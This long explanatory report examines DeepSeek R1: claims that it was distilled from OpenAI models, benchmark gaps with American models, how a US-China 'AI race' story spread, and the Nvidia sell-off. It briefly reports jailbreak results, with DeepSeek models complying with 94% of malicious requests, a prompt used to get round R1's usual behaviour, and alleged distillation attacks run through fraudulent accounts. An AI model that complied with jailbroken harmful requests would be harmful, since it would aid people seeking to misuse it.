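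In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges only unintended exposure to answers from OpenAI's models on web pages. It also told the referees of the Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed to copy them.

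Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that the company's disclosures don't fully explain where the data used between V3 and R1 came from. Some of the 200,000 general examples in R1's training came from the data that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. If DeepSeek deliberately used OpenAI's outputs, it more likely did so in preparing this data than in the reinforcement learning, which needed only problems with checkable answers.

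Researchers have also looked for traces of OpenAI's models in R1's behaviour, with mixed results.

- In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), a prompt designed to get around R1's usual behaviour led it to describe itself as an AI developed by OpenAI. A model could pick this up from web pages full of ChatGPT's answers, so it fits DeepSeek's account as well as OpenAI's.
- Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs*, found DeepSeek's output most similar to that of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, not OpenAI's GPT. They were comparing models on classifying short texts, however, and had not designed a test for distillation.
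- *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compared R1 with several possible teachers, using an older DeepSeek model as a baseline. OpenAI's o1 came near the top, but so did QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba had released in November 2024. The researchers call the result preliminary, partly because a model may have several teachers.

In a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". But according to Taipei Times, the memo mostly concerns continuing efforts to train DeepSeek's next models. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing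 distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These accusations make it easier to believe that DeepSeek would distill a rival's model, but they are not evidence of how it trained R1 in 2024.

The public evidence suggests that R1 had indirect exposure to OpenAI's outputs. Deliberate use is plausible but unproven, and the main gain in reasoning probably didn't depend on it. Some people in Washington now treat deliberate use as settled, however. Yusuf Mahmood told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 with the "first highly publicized distillation attack".

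FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that distillation contradicts DeepSeek's claim of low costs. Distillation wouldn't directly contradict that claim, because V3's training run would have used the same number of chip-hours whatever text the model was trained on. But if DeepSeek did distill OpenAI's models, it would have saved on research by using OpenAI's work, and R1 would be weaker evidence that a Chinese company could reach the frontier without an American model to learn from.

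### The gap since R1

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, compared R1 and two newer DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Even DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

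Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department's evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The department had a stake in that conclusion, and the comparison is weak evidence of where DeepSeek stood in January 2025, because the American models included GPT-5, which came out more than six months after R1. The evaluation also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

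CAISI (2026) gave a more useful measure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It borrowed a statistical method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model i solves task j is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that every 200 points tripled the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 12.5 times better. On a task that V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

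V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and CAISI found that the best Chinese models had generally trailed the best American ones by roughly that long. The gap looked like two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. DeepSeek had also regained its cost advantage, with V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

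The eight-month gap that CAISI measured in 2026 is close to Amodei's estimate that V3 matched American models 7 to 10 months older, though his figure was a judgement. R1 came only four months after OpenAI announced o1, but it matched o1 mainly in mathematics and competitive programming, where the new training method worked best. The overall gap in 2026 therefore looks much like the gap when V3 came out.

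Britain's AI Security Institute found a somewhat smaller gap in cybersecurity. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the institute put the leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute found a somewhat longer gap on tests that required a long series of steps.

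## How did a model release become the story of a race within a week?

R1 came out on a Monday, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and for most of that week it was news mainly to people who follow AI. By Tuesday of the following week, the Democratic leader in the Senate was warning about China reaching AGI first. The table counts days from R1's release.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about −25 | DeepSeek releases V3 and publishes its training cost |
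| 10 January 2025 | −10 | DeepSeek releases its phone app |
| 20 January | 0 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI |
| 21 January | 1 | Scale AI's advertisement tells Trump that America must win "the AI war" |
| 26 January | 6 | Andreessen posts that R1 is AI's Sputnik moment; the app reaches the top of the US App Store |
| 27 January | 7 | Nvidia's shares plunge; Schumer gives his first speech; Trump speaks of a "wake-up call" |
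| 28 January | 8 | Schumer gives his second speech, about AGI |

Word of R1 had begun to spread before the weekend. A commentary from the following week, *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week*, mentions non-technical business leaders at Davos asking about it. But the app was what most people noticed. Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play* puts it first on the American chart on Sunday 26 January, up from 31st a couple of days earlier. (Reuters, in Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), gives Monday.) More than 80% of the app's downloads had come in the previous seven days, so almost all of its popularity came after R1's release.

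*Into the deep* (Booth and Milmo, 2025) reports that Andreessen posted at 2.16pm California time that Sunday. His six-word post didn't mention China, claim that the United States was behind or propose a response, but anyone who knew the history of Sputnik could infer all three. By nine the next morning in New York, before the stock market opened, Hetzner was writing of a "technological arms race" that China might be about to lead. The race story therefore reached the press before the sell-off, although the sell-off gave it a much bigger audience.

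### From a chatbot to AGI in two speeches

Schumer first raised the subject in the Senate on 27 January. His speech, titled *Artificial Intelligence* in the Congressional Record, refers to "today's announcement from China", though R1 had been released a week earlier. The big news that day was the app and the share prices, and he seems to have mistaken the day of the reaction for the day of the release. The speech was short and fairly conventional, and it didn't mention AGI. He said that competitors would use every opportunity to overtake America's lead in technology, and that the country would fall behind if Congress didn't act.

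He did the next day, in a longer speech that opened with Sputnik and the space race. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts* has the text, and the argument goes like this:

1. DeepSeek has built a chatbot that runs more efficiently than American ones and cost much less to develop.
2. This makes it "all but official" that China is catching up in AI.
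3. If America falls behind in AI, it will fall behind everywhere, including economically and militarily.
4. All this is "nothing compared to what will happen" if China reaches AGI first, which America must not allow.

The second step is reasonable, given R1's scores. The fourth step changes the subject. A cheap chatbot doesn't show that anyone is close to AGI, or that the first country to reach it would gain a permanent advantage. If the advantage weren't permanent, coming second might be harmful but not disastrous. Schumer argued for neither point, probably because many people in Washington already believed both.

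He also said the app had reached the top of the App Store "within hours" of DeepSeek's announcement. It took six days from the release of R1, and sixteen from the release of the app. The mistake makes the event seem more sudden and unforeseeable, and so more like a satellite launch, than it was.

In the terms of securitization theory, Schumer had presented AI as a matter of national survival, but he asked for ordinary political measures such as bipartisan legislation and investment, continuing work he had led in the previous Congress. He said on both days that the news was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority.

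On 27 January, Trump told House Republicans in Miami that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". His remarks were much more relaxed than "wake-up call" suggests. The official transcript, in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), shows a long speech, mostly about immigration, tariffs and taxes, with a short passage on AI in which he used the word "positive" four times. He reasoned that American companies would adopt the cheaper method too and get the same result for less money, if the claims were true, which he said nobody really knew. He was talking about commercial competition and did not mention AGI.

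Other Republicans were less cheerful. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasted the president with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reported a wide range of opinions about the model in the Senate. Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether it was really as powerful as DeepSeek said. John Cornyn, a Republican, passed on a suggestion that China might be lying. Two other Republicans, Mike Rounds and Ted Cruz, also differed. Rounds thought the United States was on the right track, while Cruz blamed DeepSeek's progress on Biden's policies. All four senators assumed that the United States was in a contest with China.

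### A week's delay, measured on Bluesky

The best measurement of how attention spread comes from the social network Bluesky. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) studied 17 communities of 277 to 3,535 accounts each, six connected with AI and eleven with academic disciplines. It identified their members through "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts that users share with newcomers. For each community, it mapped who followed whom and collected every post between 1 January and 1 March 2025 that contained "deepseek" or "deep seek".

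They wanted to separate two reasons for posting. A user might react directly to the news, or might pick up the topic from other users. For this they adapted a model from the study of epidemics, in which a person is susceptible, infected or recovered. Here "infected" means that the user has posted about DeepSeek in the past 24 hours. The chance I_i that user i is in this state changes as follows:

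dI_i/dt = β S_i e_i + μ S_i − γ I_i

S_i is the chance that the user has not yet posted about DeepSeek, and e_i is the expected number of accounts they follow that are currently posting about it. The first term represents spread through the network, with strength β. The second represents direct response to outside news, at rate μ, and the third represents people losing interest, at rate γ.

The difficulty is telling β from μ. Huynh and colleagues looked at users who, on 27 January, followed nobody who was posting about DeepSeek. These users couldn't have picked up the topic from the accounts they followed, so the rate at which they started posting gives μ for that day. Dividing it by the rate in a quiet period shows how strongly a group responded directly. With μ and γ fixed, the researchers chose the β that best reproduced the observed curve. They summarised spreading as

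R₀ = (β/γ) × λ

where λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of who follows whom, measures how well the network's structure can amplify a topic. If R₀ is above 1, posting can snowball. If it is below 1, posting dies out unless outside news keeps it going. These are the results for eight of the eleven groups with enough data for a reliable fit.

| Group | Share who posted | Direct response, times normal | R₀ at peak |
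|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI activists | 19.8% | 112 | 1.81 |
| Anti-AI activists | 16.0% | 110 | 1.08 |
| AI researchers | 10.7% | 19 | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 | 1.03 |
| Political science | 4.0% | 110 | 1.28 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 | 1.40 |
| Genetics and biotech | 2.0% | 76 | 0.74 |

Groups with a strong direct response to the news did not reliably keep spreading it. Pro-AI and anti-AI activists reacted almost equally at first, but the pro-AI group kept discussing the subject and peaked a day and a half later. Economists had one of the largest direct responses but spread the subject very little afterwards. The ratios need careful reading because a group that had barely mentioned DeepSeek before 27 January will have a very high one. AI researchers probably have the lowest ratio because they were already discussing DeepSeek.

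After the release on 20 January, activity rose slightly among AI researchers, computer scientists, engineers and a general AI group. It stayed largely flat for another week in the groups further from the subject. Then it rose in almost every group at once, and in ten of the eleven it peaked on 28 January, eight days after the release. DeepSeek's spike was the tallest for any of the five model families that the researchers tracked up to August 2026.

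The R₀ figures are less certain than the dates. The model allows for outside news only on 27 January, so it counts someone who read about DeepSeek in a newspaper on the 28th as having picked up the topic from other users, which probably inflates R₀. The researchers chose 27 January themselves, based on press coverage, app rankings and the fall in share prices, and they give no margins of error. Starter packs also over-represent prominent accounts.

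The study measures attention to DeepSeek, not belief in a race. It counts a post quoting Andreessen the same as a post asking how to install the app. It supports the view that most people reacted to the events of 26 and 27 January rather than to the release itself, but it can't show how many saw those events as a contest between countries.

### Why the story was ready

The narrative that AI is a race between the United States and China, which one side will win, was about seven years old when DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history by a journalist who has also studied the subject with academics, dates American fears of losing to 2017.

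In July of that year China's State Council published a national AI plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its three targets as keeping pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025, and becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Americans mostly remembered the 2030 target. The State Council also described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results. It admitted that China lacked major original work in theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and discussed health care and the ageing population at length.

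In 2017, according to Transformer, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS used a sponsored article in The Atlantic to describe AI as a contest at least as important as the space race. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

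The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the idea of an AI race official standing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, whose 15 members came from government, business and universities. Its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* said that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission wanted more research funding, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was later one of the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022.

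At this stage the argument was mainly about military power and industry. AGI became central after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when three ideas missing from Schumer's speech became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and a Chinese model only four months behind o1 is alarming. If AGI comes gradually, or the second country can catch up within a year, R1 is little more than evidence of a strong competitor. People could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same benchmark scores, depending on whether they accepted these ideas.

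Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the case most dramatically in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy. The same year, Amodei proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while keeping the best chips from their rivals. Andreessen, who opposed safety regulation, had already written that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance with it, so his Sputnik post repeated a view he had held for some time.

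Alexandr Wang's full-page advertisement in The Washington Post came the day after R1, with the words "America Must Win the AI War". It is unlikely to have been a response to R1, since a campaign like this usually takes more than a day to prepare. The accompanying letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, doesn't name DeepSeek, though it says that China had made very powerful advances "in the past month alone", which fits V3. Wang made five requests of the new president:

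- more government spending on AI, with less of it going to algorithms and more to computing power and data;
- a review of regulations affecting the AI workforce;
- federal agencies with their data ready for AI by 2027;
- cheap energy for AI;
- regulation by sector and use, with government standards for testing advanced models.

Scale AI already had contracts with the Defense Department, and at least two of the five requests would probably have brought it more business. Wang was still talking about the "AI war" in a television interview later that week (transcribed by GoTranscript). The diagnosis and a list of remedies were already in print when Andreessen posted, and R1's release provided an event to connect them to.

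### What people gained from it

The race was useful to groups that wanted quite different things. Transformer and the politicians' own statements give plenty of examples.

- Defence technology companies used it to argue for military AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI a $249 million deal.
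- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. It cited the race in asking for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data.
- Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips abroad, said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.
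- Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have made companies test powerful models for safety. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and it reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion.

The story was also useful to politicians, and nearly everyone who cited DeepSeek that week drew a conclusion they already held. Schumer used R1 to justify an existing legislative programme. Cruz treated it as evidence against Biden, and David Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. The story of a race was also one of the few things the parties agreed on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing that May at which Cruz said America had to beat China in the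 AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

Critics think these interests largely explain the narrative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed and promoted the narrative. A critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. (Whether China was racing is a separate question that depends on what China did.) In *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, Povolny (2025) says the arms race is about profit. One of Povolny's examples is Palantir's technology chief, who told Wall Street analysts that the real lesson of the episode was "that we are at war with China".

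Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment*, attributes the reaction more to fear than to money, and thinks people would have celebrated the model without the global tumult if researchers at an American university had built it. Google's cheaper reasoning model caused little stir a month earlier, which partly supports this view. But the comparison is imperfect because Google didn't publish its model's weights and was already known to be a leader in AI.

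### The open-source version

Some people used the Sputnik label to argue for giving more technology away. Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made this case on 31 January in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*. Rampell argued that Washington had worried about China copying open American models, and now a Chinese company had released one that American companies wanted to copy. In Rampell's view, trying to contain the technology had therefore limited America's lead, and the way to win was open innovation and light regulation.

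The observation about copying is a good one, and Cornyn made a similar point when he called the open model "good news" that American companies could build on. Rampell describes the old policy less fairly. He writes that Biden's executive order sought to bar open source, but Biden's AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict open-weight models.

The essay also presents AI as a race. Rampell thinks the Sputnik comparison understates what is at stake, because whoever controls AI will control the answers to questions such as what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Povolny acknowledges that R1 refused to discuss Tiananmen, but also found that Google's Gemini would list Xi Jinping's human rights abuses while declining similar questions about Benjamin Netanyahu. American companies were therefore restricting political answers too. Rampell also wants open models to spread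 to everyone, which is in some tension with the idea of a race, because it becomes harder for any country to win by having them. Warner saw the same problem, and said that there were security concerns but that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle.

### Were they sincere?

Many advocates of the race story were probably sincere. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that some probably believe it while others may be inflating the threat on purpose. Even people with no financial stake had real grounds to believe in a dangerous contest. China's government had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI and to use civilian research for defence, and by January 2025 a Chinese company had a model near the frontier.

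A claim can be true even when the people making it have an interest in it. Anthropic and Nvidia both said they wanted America to win, but they held opposite views on chip controls, and each view fit the company's commercial interests. This suggests that interests influenced the remedies people proposed more than whether they believed in the contest. The best evidence of outright salesmanship is Altman's alleged Manhattan Project, and that evidence rests on one official's later conclusion.

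It's also hard to tell the two motives apart from outside. The companies most eager to warn about China knew more about AI than the officials they were warning, who can't easily check such claims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats. The paper also warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the narrative takes hold. That could happen whether or not the Americans promoting the narrative were sincere.

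## Why did the stock market fall, and did the fall last?

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and it lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in American history. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a loss of $279 billion in September 2024. Chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI together lost more than $1 trillion, according to The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025).

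Some reports put Nvidia's loss at $593 billion because they used a slightly different closing price. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* gives $118.58, while The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025) gives $118.42. Across Nvidia's roughly 24.5 billion shares, the 16-cent difference comes to about $4 billion. The $593 billion figure is probably more accurate, because Taboga's later data show a 17.0% fall, which matches a drop from Friday's price of $142.62 to $118.42. A close of $118.58 would make the fall 16.9%.

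Nvidia's loss was a record partly because the company was so big. Several others fell further in percentage terms.

| Company | Business | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | data-centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | chips | −17.4% |
| Oracle | cloud computing, Stargate partner | −13.8% |
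| SoftBank | investment, Stargate partner | −8.3% |
| ASML | chipmaking machines | −7% |

Big buyers of Nvidia's chips did much better. Microsoft fell 2.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent company, 4.2%, while Amazon rose 0.2% and Meta 1.9%.

### The investors' reasoning

The sellers' argument had four steps.

1. R1 performs about as well as o1, and DeepSeek says it trained the underlying model for less than $6 million on deliberately weakened chips.
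2. A company can therefore build a leading model with far less compute than analysts had assumed.
3. AI companies will therefore order fewer chips than forecast, and will need fewer data centres and less electricity.
4. Nvidia's share price depends on years of growing orders, so the shares are worth less.

Shares in Vistra, a Texas electricity company, were among the best-performing in America in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need its power. DeepSeek's release made investors doubt that demand, and Vistra lost more than a quarter of its value.

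The second step was weaker than it looked, because the saving over comparable American training runs was probably only fourfold to thirtyfold. But even a fourfold saving would hurt Nvidia badly if orders fell in proportion. The third step matters more. It assumes companies would keep building the same models and answering the same number of questions with fewer chips.

Investors could sell without being sure the argument was right. Suppose they thought Nvidia would be worth half as much if the argument was right, and the same as before if it was wrong. A 17% fall would then mean they gave the argument about a one-in-three chance. They also had a lot to lose, since Nvidia's shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, or more than ninefold in two years. AI shares had jumped again the previous Wednesday, after Trump announced Stargate.

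### The Jevons paradox

The standard reply to the third step is the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. When each unit of a resource does more work, the work gets cheaper, and people may want so much more of that work that total use of the resource rises.

Whether they do depends on how much usage grows. Imagine a company that answers a million questions a day with 100 chips costing $20,000 each. A new model then needs only a tenth of the computing power per question, and the company cuts its prices to match.

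| Questions a day afterwards | Chips needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | $200,000 |
| 5 million | 50 | $1 million |
| 10 million | 100 | $2 million |
| 20 million | 200 | $4 million |

A hypothetical company spends $2 million on chips before its AI becomes ten times as efficient. If its use of AI then grows fivefold, it needs half as many chips, and Nvidia's shareholders were right to worry. If use grows twentyfold, it needs twice as many. If use grows by the same factor as efficiency, it needs the same number.

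Economists express this through the price elasticity of demand, ε. If use is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the price, then total spending, which is price times use, is proportional to p^(1−ε). When the price falls, spending rises if ε is greater than 1 and falls if ε is less than 1. For a tenfold price cut, fivefold growth in use corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7, and twentyfold growth to about 1.3.

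The example assumes that the whole price cut comes from efficiency, but Epoch AI attributed most of the 27-fold price gap between R1 and o1 to DeepSeek's thinner profit margins. A lower margin encourages people to use more AI without reducing the number of chips each answer requires, so it helps chipmakers. Training savings also work differently, because developers usually spend them on a better model, as Amodei pointed out.

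On the day of the sell-off, analysts at the investment firm Cantor wrote that AI companies would end up "wanting more compute, not less", and recommended buying Nvidia's shares. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* quotes a similar response from Nvidia, which praised R1 and said that running such models takes large numbers of its chips. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but reasoning models do write very long answers, which take a lot of computing to produce.

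Still, the paradox is only a possibility, and nobody in January 2025 knew the elasticity of demand for AI. Sellers were betting that it was low, at least for the next few years, and buyers that it was high.

### Kimi K3

Another Chinese release offers a comparison with the R1 sell-off. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Like R1, K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, but it wasn't especially cheap. It cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and it generated about twice as many tokens as the median model. Running the whole index with K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

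Taboga compared how prices moved around the two releases.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share indices** | | |
| World | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| World technology | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| World semiconductors | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| **American companies** | | |
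| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | n/a | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | n/a | −1.8% |
| **Chinese companies** | | |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies were affected. After R1, the losses were mainly at businesses that supply computing power. The worst losses after K3 were at other Chinese AI developers, above all Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), which had made the best open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also develop AI models but have large businesses outside AI, lost little.

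Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two releases. R1 suggested that leading models needed fewer chips, which was bad news for chipmakers. K3 suggested that one more company could make a leading model at roughly the usual cost, which was bad news for companies selling competing models.

Taboga warns that the returns are "not estimates of causal effects". Companies were reporting their earnings during both windows. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The figures are not upper limits on the effect of each release either, because good news elsewhere may have hidden part of it. The choice of dates was also partly a judgement. Taboga measures from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, so the R1 figures cover one day's trading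 and the K3 figures two. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges and are not directly comparable with those for ordinary shares.

Zhipu and MiniMax have no share prices for January 2025, so nobody can tell whether investors would have sold off their shares after R1 too. The difference between Nvidia's losses is more informative, but semiconductor shares fell generally, so it is hard to say how much of the 4.6% fall was due to K3.

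The evidence that DeepSeek caused most of the stock market's fall in January 2025 is fairly strong. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) mentions other news that day, including Trump's threat of tariffs on Colombia and the interest-rate decisions due that week. Neither would explain why Vertiv lost 30% of its value while Meta gained.

### Who gained?

If AI becomes cheaper, companies that use it should benefit. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, looked for this effect among American companies, excluding those that make AI models or the hardware for them. Zhao counted how often managers mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. The median company never mentioned it, so Zhao classified any company that did as highly exposed.

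For each company i, Zhao calculated a cumulative abnormal return:

CAR_i = Σ_t (R_it − E[R_it])

R_it is the company's actual return on day t, and E[R_it] is the return that a standard model predicts from the whole market's return and from the differences in return between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive ones. Adding up the daily gap between the two from 21 to 28 January gives the part of the company's return that these general movements don't explain.

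Highly exposed companies did 1.2% better than the rest, a difference worth about $200 billion across 733 companies. The effect was larger for companies that were short of money and for those with secrets to protect, which fits the idea that they valued a free model they could run on their own computers. AI providers and hardware suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6%. Zhao found a stronger gain among Chinese companies. Of 925 Chinese companies that answered a question about DeepSeek, 23.2% had already deployed it and 31.6% planned to.

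The window also includes the Stargate announcement, which could have raised the shares of any company that talked a lot about AI. Stargate probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Zhao got similar results from a three-day window ending on 28 January, after the Stargate rally. The gain also persisted over the following month. But the study is preliminary, and the 1.2% gain is relative to less exposed companies, so the $200 billion figure assumes that R1 did not raise their shares. Even if the figure is right, it is only about a third of what Nvidia alone lost.

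Investors don't usually treat a new model as bad news for companies tied to AI. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. In the five days around a release by a leading developer, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% on average, or 0.9% after the usual adjustments. The difference was smaller for releases by other developers. The fall in AI shares after R1 was therefore unusual, and the claim about cost is the most obvious reason.

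Evidence from the bond market is less certain. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, since either way they have less reason to save. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied yields on long-term US government bonds around 47 releases, from 15 trading days before each one to 15 days after. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open-weight one.

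Björkegren offers several possible reasons, including different beliefs about who will profit from AI and how widely it will spread. In some tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend, and release dates may coincide with other news. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open-weight models, and so no sign that bond investors reacted to a developer's nationality. On 27 January itself, yields fell as investors bought government bonds for safety.

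### Chip demand up to late 2026

Nvidia's shares were up about 2% at one point on the Tuesday after the sell-off, and they later more than recovered. AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%* (2026) gives a closing price of $166.19 on 12 November 2026, about 17% above the price before the DeepSeek sell-off and 40% above the price after it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the company's loss in market value that week at about $800 billion, more than it lost on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026), the shares were then 30.5% below their record of 6 October, which implies a peak of about $239, twice the price on 27 January 2025. Investors were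 also worried that AI companies in general were overvalued.

The shares remained volatile. On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 fell 1.47% after a report that Nvidia was delaying a quarterly filing, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The index lost almost exactly as much after R1 and after K3, so a market-wide fall of this size is very weak evidence for any particular cause.

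Nvidia's sales are a better test of the sellers' argument, because that argument was about chip orders. These figures come from Taboga and Nvidia.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96 billion |
| October 2026 | $116 billion |

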